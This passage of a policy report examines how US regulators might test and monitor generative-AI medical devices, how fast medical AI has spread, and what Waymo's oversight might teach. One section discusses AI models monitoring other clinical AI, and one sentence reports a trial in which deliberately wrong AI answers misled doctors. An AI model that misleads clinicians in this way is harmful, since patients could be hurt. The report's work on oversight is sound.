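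A product's risk rating would depend on both how much the software does on its own and how risky the task is. Among products that only give information, advice on adjusting an insulin dose carries much more risk than advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash. Among products that act on their own, software that prescribed antibiotics for confirmed strep throat would get a lower rating than software that started clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower the rating if the rest of the answer tells the patient what to do. The FDA would also count unnecessary referrals as harm, so a chatbot couldn't pass by sending everyone to the emergency department.

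The FDA would test the software before it is sold, somewhat as medical schools and licensing boards test doctors. The first stage, benchmarking, would test the finished product on large numbers of standard questions and conversations. The product's instructions and safety filters would be included because testing the underlying model alone would not be enough.

| Area tested | What the FDA would look for |
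|---|---|
| Safety | Recognizing emergencies, staying within the approved purpose, admitting uncertainty |
| Clinical skill | Knowledge of current guidelines, good follow-up questions, correct dose calculations, clear explanations |
| Consistency | Similar answers when a question is repeated or reworded, and for patients with different accents or reading levels |
| Independent action | Noticing when a tool has failed, and stopping for human approval before an irreversible step |

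The second stage would check whether a product with good scores also performs well in clinical use. A maker could test the product on past patients' questions, or run it in a clinic with its answers hidden from staff. The maker could also use actors trained to play patients, have clinicians judge the product's work on real cases, or run a prospective study. The FDA would expect more evidence for riskier products and would not always require a prospective study. Microsoft's simulation would probably fit best in the first stage.

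When a question has no single correct answer, the FDA suggests comparing the software with the consensus of a clinician panel or with the median clinician. The choice could decide whether a product passes. Physicians in Microsoft's study diagnosed 47% of the emergency cases correctly, so a device that scored 50% might beat the median clinician while getting half the diagnoses wrong.

Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA didn't explain which generative AI functions are devices, how much evidence each level of risk requires, or how those levels correspond to the three existing device classes. Formal policy could take years. The FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, then issued its main guidance documents years later.

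### Monitoring software whose answers vary

Software that detects brain bleeds gives one of two results, which can be checked against a diagnosis. A language model can word an answer in many ways and respond differently to the same question. A ten-turn conversation with only five plausible replies at each turn could take almost ten million paths. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026) quotes the FDA as acknowledging that the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical".

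When a patient asks a chatbot about a headache that has lasted three days, more than one answer can be acceptable. One good doctor might first ask about fever and a stiff neck, while another might suggest a painkiller and list the symptoms that require urgent care. An answer that recommends the painkiller but omits those symptoms could be dangerous even if every sentence in it is true. A hospital can't detect that omission by matching the answer against a diagnosis code, so someone has to read the answer and judge it.

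The FDA suggests that makers could repeat the original benchmarks at intervals, track signs of declining performance, and have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations. Such reviews can miss rare errors. If one answer in 1,000 were dangerous, a clinician who read 500 answers a month would have about a 61% chance of seeing no dangerous answers in a given month. Another language model could read far more, and the FDA asks whether AI could do some of the monitoring. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues recommend that the judge come from a different model family than the model it checks. Even then, both models may have learned the same mistaken advice from similar texts, so people would still need to check some of the answers the judge accepts.

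Unlike most radiology software, a device built on another company's language model can change when that company updates the model, without any action by the device's maker. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists other parts that can change, including the device's standing instructions, its safety filters and the way it looks up information. If a maker tests its device in March and the supplier replaces the model in June, the March results no longer apply to the device in use, and the maker may not know it. A preauthorized change plan helps only with changes the maker expected and can test before release.

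The device maker can ask the model's supplier for a fixed version and advance notice of changes. It can also rerun its tests often. Innolitics proposed in 2024 that makers do so every night to catch unannounced changes, which would work for any change that affects the model's answers to the test questions. The FDA suggests letting suppliers file confidential information about a model, including its training data, its known failures in health care and any promise to announce updates, which device makers could then refer to in their applications. But filing would be voluntary, and the agency acknowledges that suppliers have "limited incentive to disclose". The supplier's general-purpose model may not be a medical device, so the FDA's main power is over a device maker that may not control the model.

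Doctors and patients also ask a model different things as they gain experience with it, so the original test questions become less representative. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues expect that complaints and reports of serious events will not be enough to detect problems, and that monitoring will be harder because the data is split between organizations. For example, a chatbot company has the conversation, but the hospital that later treats the patient has the diagnosis.

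Despite these difficulties, the FDA is considering whether to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about generative AI devices in exchange for more monitoring after sale. Innolitics, which sells its services to device makers, strongly supports the idea. It argues that a study before sale tests one version of a product in one group of patients, while monitoring can find failures nobody predicted. It also argues that small companies may run out of money before they finish a large study. The first argument is persuasive for software that changes often. But patients would bear the risk until monitoring found a problem, and the lack of adverse event reports for 244 authorized products suggests that current monitoring often finds little.

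Lenz (2026) adds in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA may need new legal powers to carry out its monitoring ideas. The agency has said that data collected after a device goes on sale could make up for uncertainty beforehand, but in her firm's experience it has been reluctant to accept this in practice.

### Responses to the FDA

*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, health care providers and companies sent the FDA hundreds of comments. They disagree mainly about who is responsible for performance and how strictly the agency should treat products for patients.

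Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups want developers to be responsible for safety and performance because developers are best equipped to evaluate their products. This makes sense for faults in the model, which a small clinic is unlikely to find. But a developer can't easily tell whether doctors at a particular hospital have stopped reading the drafts they sign. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, divides the work similarly. She told MedTech Dive that vendors should make sure their products keep working well, which in her experience doesn't always happen, and that hospitals should vet the tools and use them responsibly.

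Business groups worry more about unclear or excessive rules. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports judging risk by how independently a device acts and the consequences, but asks for objective criteria with worked examples. It argues that without them, two reviewers might rate the same product differently, and companies might design products to stay just below a risk boundary. It also opposes testing for general "competency" and prefers tests of the specific tasks a device will perform. These two approaches to testing differ less than they appear to, since the FDA would choose its benchmarks according to each product's intended use.

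The Chamber's objection to treating patient-facing products as riskier is more substantial. The Chamber compares a tool that helps a patient prepare for an appointment with one that recommends an immediate change of medication. The first is clearly safer, because a doctor will hear the patient's questions before anything happens. But the FDA has good reason to rate a product that advises patients to act at once as riskier than one that gives doctors the same advice, because most patients can't recognize a wrong answer.

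Some patient advocates want the agency to go further. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, called for more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health. That would cover the general-purpose products that patients already use, which the discussion paper largely does not address. It would also be a major change for an agency that regulates products by intended use, and would probably require Congress to act.

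### The four dates

| | Language models in clinical care |
|---|---|
| First available | November 2022 (ChatGPT), without FDA authorization |
| Wide use | By early 2026 among physicians |
| Evidence from outside the maker | Many tests of accuracy; no clear date for routine care |
| Action on that evidence | No clear date; the FDA asked for comments in August 2026 |

These dates cover many products, so they are rougher than dates for a single device. Independent evidence also goes out of date faster, because a supplier may replace a model before researchers publish their test of it.

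## Warning time and monitoring capacity for more capable systems

Where both dates are known, the AI systems in the preceding sections took roughly three to ten years to go from first availability to wide use. Hospitals could have used those years to find problems, but few regularly measured how well the systems worked. More capable AI may leave less time, because a doctor can start using a general chatbot without waiting for a hospital to buy or install anything.

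### The four dates compared

| System | First available | Wide use in the US | Evidence from outside the maker | Action on that evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAD for mammograms | 1998 | By 2008 | 2007 | No clear date |
| IDx-DR eye exam | 2018 | Not reached by 2023 | By 2021 | No clear date |
| Viz.ai stroke alert | 2018 | About 2022 | By 2021 | No clear date |
| Aidoc brain bleed software | 2018 | Unknown | By 2021 | New label by 2022 |
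| Newer AI for mammograms | 2018 | About 2024 | 2023 | No clear date |
| Epic sepsis model, version 1 | 2018 | By 2021 | June 2021 | Revised model in 2022 |
| AI for colonoscopy | 2021 | Unknown | By 2023 | No clear date |
| TruDi's AI features | 2021 | Unknown | None on accuracy | No clear date |
| Epic sepsis model, version 2 | 2022 | By August 2025 | 2025 | No clear date |
| Language models | November 2022 | By early 2026 | No clear date for routine care | No clear date |

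HeartFlow is missing because researchers disagree about when the FDA first authorized it, and because few patients receive its analysis even at hospitals that offer it. Six of the ten systems have a date for wide use, so the intervals can be calculated.

| System | From availability to wide use | Outside evidence, relative to wide use | From evidence to action |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAD for mammograms | Up to 10 years | About 1 year before | No dated action |
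| Newer AI for mammograms | About 6 years | About 1 year before | No dated action |
| Viz.ai stroke alert | About 4 years | About 1 year before | No dated action |
| Epic sepsis model, version 1 | Up to 3 years | Same year | About 1 year for Epic; 26 to 41 months for four health systems |
| Epic sepsis model, version 2 | Up to 3 years | Same year | No dated action |
| Language models | Just over 3 years | Unknown | No dated action |

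Some intervals are maximums because they end on the date when someone measured wide use, which may have begun earlier. Epic's first model, for example, may have been in hundreds of hospitals well before 2021.

In all five cases where both dates are known, outside evidence appeared within about a year of wide use. This is partly because researchers can't study a product in ordinary care until enough hospitals use it. Evidence that appears a year before wide use can still be too late for most buyers. CAD, for example, had mostly spread before Fenton's team published in 2007.

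The cases differ more in what happened after the evidence appeared. Epic and Aidoc changed their products within about a year, but hospitals were slower to replace Epic's first model. There is no record of a regulator restricting any of the ten systems because of outside evidence about its accuracy. For newer mammography AI, the Swedish results were favorable and gave no reason for restrictions, but the lack of action on CAD is harder to excuse.

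These ten systems are much better documented than most. Researchers and journalists tend to study products that are popular or in trouble, so a typical authorized device probably has fewer users and less outside evidence. The intervals can't be used to estimate an average for medical AI.

### The argument that slow adoption gives society time

The best-known case for expecting a long warning time is *AI as Normal Technology*, which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They distinguish four steps that people often treat as one. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people decide to use the products, and organizations change how they work. Each step takes time, and most harm and benefit come from the later ones. A sudden improvement in AI models would therefore not cause an equally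 sudden change in hospitals.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI adoption to be slowest where mistakes have serious consequences. They examined about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods. They think this is because developers can't test a complex model in every situation where it will be used, and because regulators such as the FDA enforce caution. They also point to driverless cars, which took more than two decades to develop because companies could not safely expand their road tests all at once.

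The argument is strongest for limits outside the AI system. A better model can't settle who is liable for a missed cancer, and it can't produce five years of patient follow-up in a month. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such limits would remain even if AI systems learned to improve themselves. Brookings (2025) makes the related point that a new technology in American health care has to win acceptance from the providers who largely control the system.

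The record of medical AI somewhat supports this view. IDx-DR had FDA authorization, a good trial and a billing code, but by 2023 it had reached very few people with diabetes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, health care AI that matches human accuracy in research often takes another three to five years to reach widespread use. The intervals in the table are about as long or longer, even though they start after the research stage, when a product became available.

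### What caused the delay

Narayanan and Kapoor's medical example, Epic's first sepsis model, fits poorly with their explanation of why organizations are slow to adopt complex AI in high-stakes work. The model was a form of logistic regression, one of the older methods they contrast with complex AI, and it reached hundreds of hospitals within three years without an FDA review. Safety concerns did not slow its adoption, and the Michigan results came out after hospitals had turned it on.

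Safety concerns also explain little of the delay after the FDA authorizes a device. AI eye exams spread more slowly than the stroke alert mainly because they fit less well into existing work and much of the saving went to someone else. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds a similar pattern across medicine, where the tools being adopted are those that fit clinicians' existing work, such as software that writes visit notes.

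Knowing why one product was delayed helps predict whether the next one will be. If hospitals wait for proof of safety, a product spreads only after someone has shown it is safe. If they wait because a product is expensive or awkward to use, the delay ends when it becomes cheap and easy to use, even if nobody has tested it properly.

In *Will Generative Artificial Intelligence Deliver on Its Promise in Health Care?* (Brynjolfsson and Wachter, 2023), the physician Robert Wachter and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson argue that generative AI would face fewer of these obstacles, though they accept that general-purpose technologies often take many years to deliver their benefits and that health care has been slower than most industries. In 2008, fewer than one in ten American hospitals had an electronic health record. Wachter said in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Transform Health Care* (Colliver,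 2023) that this was partly because hospitals or doctors had to pay for the computers while some of the savings went to insurers. AI eye exams had much the same problem.

By 2023, more than nine in ten hospitals had electronic records. Wachter expected generative AI to spread more easily because clinicians already did much of their work on computers and would need little new hardware. He thought it would begin with administrative work such as notes and letters, and the American Medical Association's 2026 survey is broadly consistent with that forecast.

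*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a more ambitious version of the argument, in which very capable systems adapt to each organization and solve their own installation problems. Such a system might shorten the year Stanford spent getting IDx-DR through its computer checks. A clinic would still need a retinal camera and someone to pay for the exam.

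### AI that doctors can use without a hospital's help

The most direct reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, a group that expects very rapid progress. It argues that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious adopters, while the most aggressive ones determine how fast AI spreads. A doctor can ask a chatbot for a second opinion on a treatment plan without the meetings, contract and staff training that a hospital needs to adopt a sepsis model.

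The AI Futures Project cites a survey in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. That figure is probably too high for doctors in general, because the survey apparently covered only those who already used language models. Narayanan and Kapoor object that figures like this combine very different uses, many of them mundane. They cite earlier American Medical Association surveys in which the share of doctors using AI to help with diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. They expect malpractice law, professional codes and device rules to stop doctors from leaving decisions to a chatbot.

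The association's 2026 survey supports them only in part. Only a minority of doctors still used AI to help with diagnosis, but the share using it to summarize research and standards of care had tripled since 2024. These summaries can change what a doctor prescribes, although the survey does not count them as help with diagnosis.

The commentary *The Adoption Problem Is Solved* describes a free clinical tool that 65% of American physicians adopted in under two years. Doctors needed only their federal ID number to sign up, so no hospital had to buy the tool or train anyone. Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (2026) identifies OpenEvidence, a service that answers clinicians' medical questions, as a dominant product of this type. By the company's count, physicians used it for 30 million questions and consultations in May 2026, nearly double the number six months earlier. That is an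 average of about 30 for each of the country's roughly one million physicians. If the count is right, this is routine use, which Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish from merely having access.

Some hospitals are also adopting AI quickly. In beSpacific's *AI Is Taking Over Hospitals*, a pathologist has lost count of the generative AI products that the medical center has introduced, none of them approved by the FDA for medical use. An article reposted by HEAL Security describes a reason for concern, a randomized trial in which deliberately wrong answers from an AI model easily misled doctors.

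Slow official adoption can also hide how much people use AI. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026) reports interviews with people working in critical infrastructure, where planning and regulatory cycles can last four or five years. Staff used AI tools their employers had not approved, often while waiting for approved ones. Such an employer could truthfully report slow adoption, but it couldn't monitor tools it didn't know its staff were using.

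A supplier can also remove a delay by changing its product. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used its "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, on any given day almost a year after they became available. They take this as a sign of how slowly people change their habits. But they also say that use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. Users did not have to learn anything. If the supplier of a chatbot that most doctors already use replaces its model in the same way, the new model will be in wide use on its first day, with almost no warning time.

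The two camps disagree less about the near future than these exchanges suggest. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay published in Asterisk in November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and three of their opponents agreed that AI would spread fairly gradually until it could do virtually everything that top humans can. They expected industries to hand tasks over to AI as those industries became convinced it was reliable.

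Another of the essay's forecasts, that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, has already proved wrong. The critique *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites an OpenAI model that disproved a central conjecture in geometry in 2026. Faster progress in mathematics doesn't mean that hospitals will adopt AI faster. But the forecast of gradual adoption assumes that organizations wait for convincing evidence, and many hospitals adopted Epic's first model without it.

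Slow adoption will probably continue to allow time to test products that need new equipment or major changes to how staff work. It offers much less protection against a cheap, general product that doctors choose for themselves, or an update to software they already have.

### Whether anyone measures in time

A second argument is that even a long delay helps only if someone measures performance during it. The mammography and sepsis studies support this, and they also show that measurements can take years to publish. Fenton's team published more than four years after the last mammogram in its data, Lehman and colleagues about six years after the last in theirs, and the Michigan sepsis team 20 months after its data ended.

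Suppose a product reaches wide use three years after its release. Researchers begin a study at the end of the first year, collect data for a year, and publish 20 months later. Their results appear 44 months after the release, eight months after wide use began. If the study found a problem, a hospital that checked its own results every three months might have found it during the second year.

Even with measurement, a warning is useful only if someone has both the authority and a reason to act on it. Most digital mammography facilities still had CAD in 2016, nine years after the first large study, and Medicare was still paying for it.

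Frequent model updates make timely measurement harder. Ren and colleagues found that the median time from an AI device's authorization to its recall was 458 days, with the middle half of recalls coming after 263 to 1,092 days. Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 for general use on June 9, 2026, and Fable 5.2 by the end of November. At that rate, a supplier would replace its model at least twice in 458 days.

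The comparison is rough because the 458 days cover only the 43 devices that makers recalled and include any time before the fault appeared. A new model may also fix an old fault. But a study of the old model can be out of date before anyone reads it. Stanford Medicine (2025) makes this point about clinical trials, noting that a sepsis algorithm can change weekly and a generative model daily. Keeping a fixed version avoids the problem, but customers go without the improvements.

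General systems may also have more problems with how people use them. Of the 43 recalled devices, 12 had reports of people using them in ways their makers did not expect. Brain bleed software has one main use, so its maker can anticipate many of the likely mistakes. A chatbot's supplier can anticipate far fewer, and retesting the model before each update would not reveal that doctors had started using it for a new purpose.

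### AI as a monitor of other AI

More capable AI could do some of the monitoring itself. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to help people keep control of AI. Their suggestions include language models that judge whether a proposed action is safe, and simpler, more reliable systems that oversee more capable ones. They are skeptical of having a person approve every output, because it removes much of the benefit of automation and the person may start approving everything without really checking.

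The best evidence from medicine comes from using language models to read radiology reports. The tests on brain bleed software showed that the models can extract most diagnoses cheaply, but people still need to check a sample. A more capable model would probably make fewer mistakes, but it would still be limited by what radiologists write, since some reports don't make clear whether the patient has a new bleed.

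A case from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), shows how much a monitor's performance depends on the information it receives. Jinoos Yazdany, who directs AI monitoring there, describes a patient who had serious side effects from tacrolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system. The doctor and patient decided to stop the drug, but according to Yazdany, the AI program writing up the visit recorded "Continue tacrolimus". A second model that read only the note might miss the error, because many patients do continue taking tacrolimus. With a recording of the visit as well, it could find the contradiction. A modest monitor with the recording could therefore do better than a very capable one without it.

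AI monitoring could greatly reduce the work people have to do. Suppose an AI program writes 10,000 visit notes and 100 contain a serious error. A second model catches 90 of the errors and wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,900 notes. Staff then check 288 notes instead of 10,000, and about a third of the 288 contain a serious error. The second model misses the other 10 errors, and to estimate that number, the hospital would also have to check a sample of the notes the model passed.

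In the example, the monitor's mistakes stay rare, but a hospital can't assume they will. The two models may make the same mistakes, and an update could change either one. The hospital therefore needs to check the monitor too, though on a much smaller sample.

Some effects of AI don't appear in its output. The framework for IMPACC, UCSF's monitoring platform, covers whether clinicians rely on AI too readily and whether they lose skills, as may have happened in the Polish colonoscopy study.

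So far, the evidence covers parts of monitoring, such as labeling reports and finding disagreements. It is hard to find a published case in which an AI monitor detected that another clinical system was getting worse in routine use and a hospital fixed the problem as a result. AI can probably make measurement much cheaper, but someone still has to give it access to the records and decide when to switch a product off.

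### What medicine could learn from driverless cars

Driverless cars can also injure people, but regulators have much better information about how they perform in ordinary use than they have for AI medical devices. American companies have to report crashes involving their driverless cars, and they know how many miles the cars have driven. Together, these numbers give a crash rate.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in more than a dozen American metropolitan areas, analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. It found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). The company did the analysis itself, and the result depends partly on which human drivers it chose for comparison. But nobody outside the companies that make TruDi and most brain bleed software could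 calculate even a rough equivalent for those products, because the number of patients isn't public.

A system that performs well on average can still have a specific fault. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Three of its cars had driven into an active construction closure on Route 101 (Technopolis News, *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide*, 2026). Another had tried to pass police who were holding back traffic (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The department called the repeated entries into construction zones "an imminent hazard to public safety".

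It was the second restriction in less than six months. The department had restricted Waymo after similar incidents on May 18, and the company had taken corrective steps. The new incidents showed that those steps had not solved the problem. The ban remains until Waymo shows that it has taken effective action. Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets but continued to carry passengers on city streets. It had offered freeway rides in five of its operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California ban* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

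This oversight also has weaknesses. The first correction failed, and the November order did not become public for six days. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Carscoops, 2026) reported that one of the two recalls had no fix yet. Still, California restricted the service twice within six months, while the health systems in the sepsis study took more than two years to replace a model that had performed poorly in an independent test.

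Narayanan and Kapoor also use driverless cars to argue that the market often rewards safety. Cruise, which was more aggressive than Waymo, had worse safety results and fell behind after losing its license. This pressure works only when customers and regulators can see which product is safer, and in medical AI they rarely can. HeartFlow, for example, reports its own errors, which makes it look worse than companies that report none.

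Medicine can't copy all of Waymo's system, because Waymo operates its own cars and so has the driving data and can stop the fleet, whereas the maker of a medical device often depends on hospitals to share data and to stop using the device. A missed bleed is also harder to notice than a car in a closed lane, and may stay hidden for months.

Makers could publish the number of patients that each software version analyzes, which is the closest equivalent to miles driven by driverless cars. Regulators could also require regular counts of certain events, regardless of fault, such as bleeds that the software missed and a radiologist later confirmed. Under the current rules, a maker must judge whether its device may have contributed to an injury before reporting it. Companies report driverless car crashes without making that judgment, so the crash count depends less on how they interpret their own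 failures.

Medicine could also restrict products more selectively. California took Waymo off freeways but left it on city streets. A similar order for brain bleed software might suspend its use on outpatients, or on one type of scanner, until the maker showed that it had fixed the problem. California could act quickly because Waymo needs a state permit that the department can change. The FDA relies mostly on makers to start recalls, so it would probably need new procedures, and perhaps new legal powers, to do the same. A hospital can already suspend a product for one group of patients on the day it finds a problem, but to find it, the hospital needs to keep separate results for that group.
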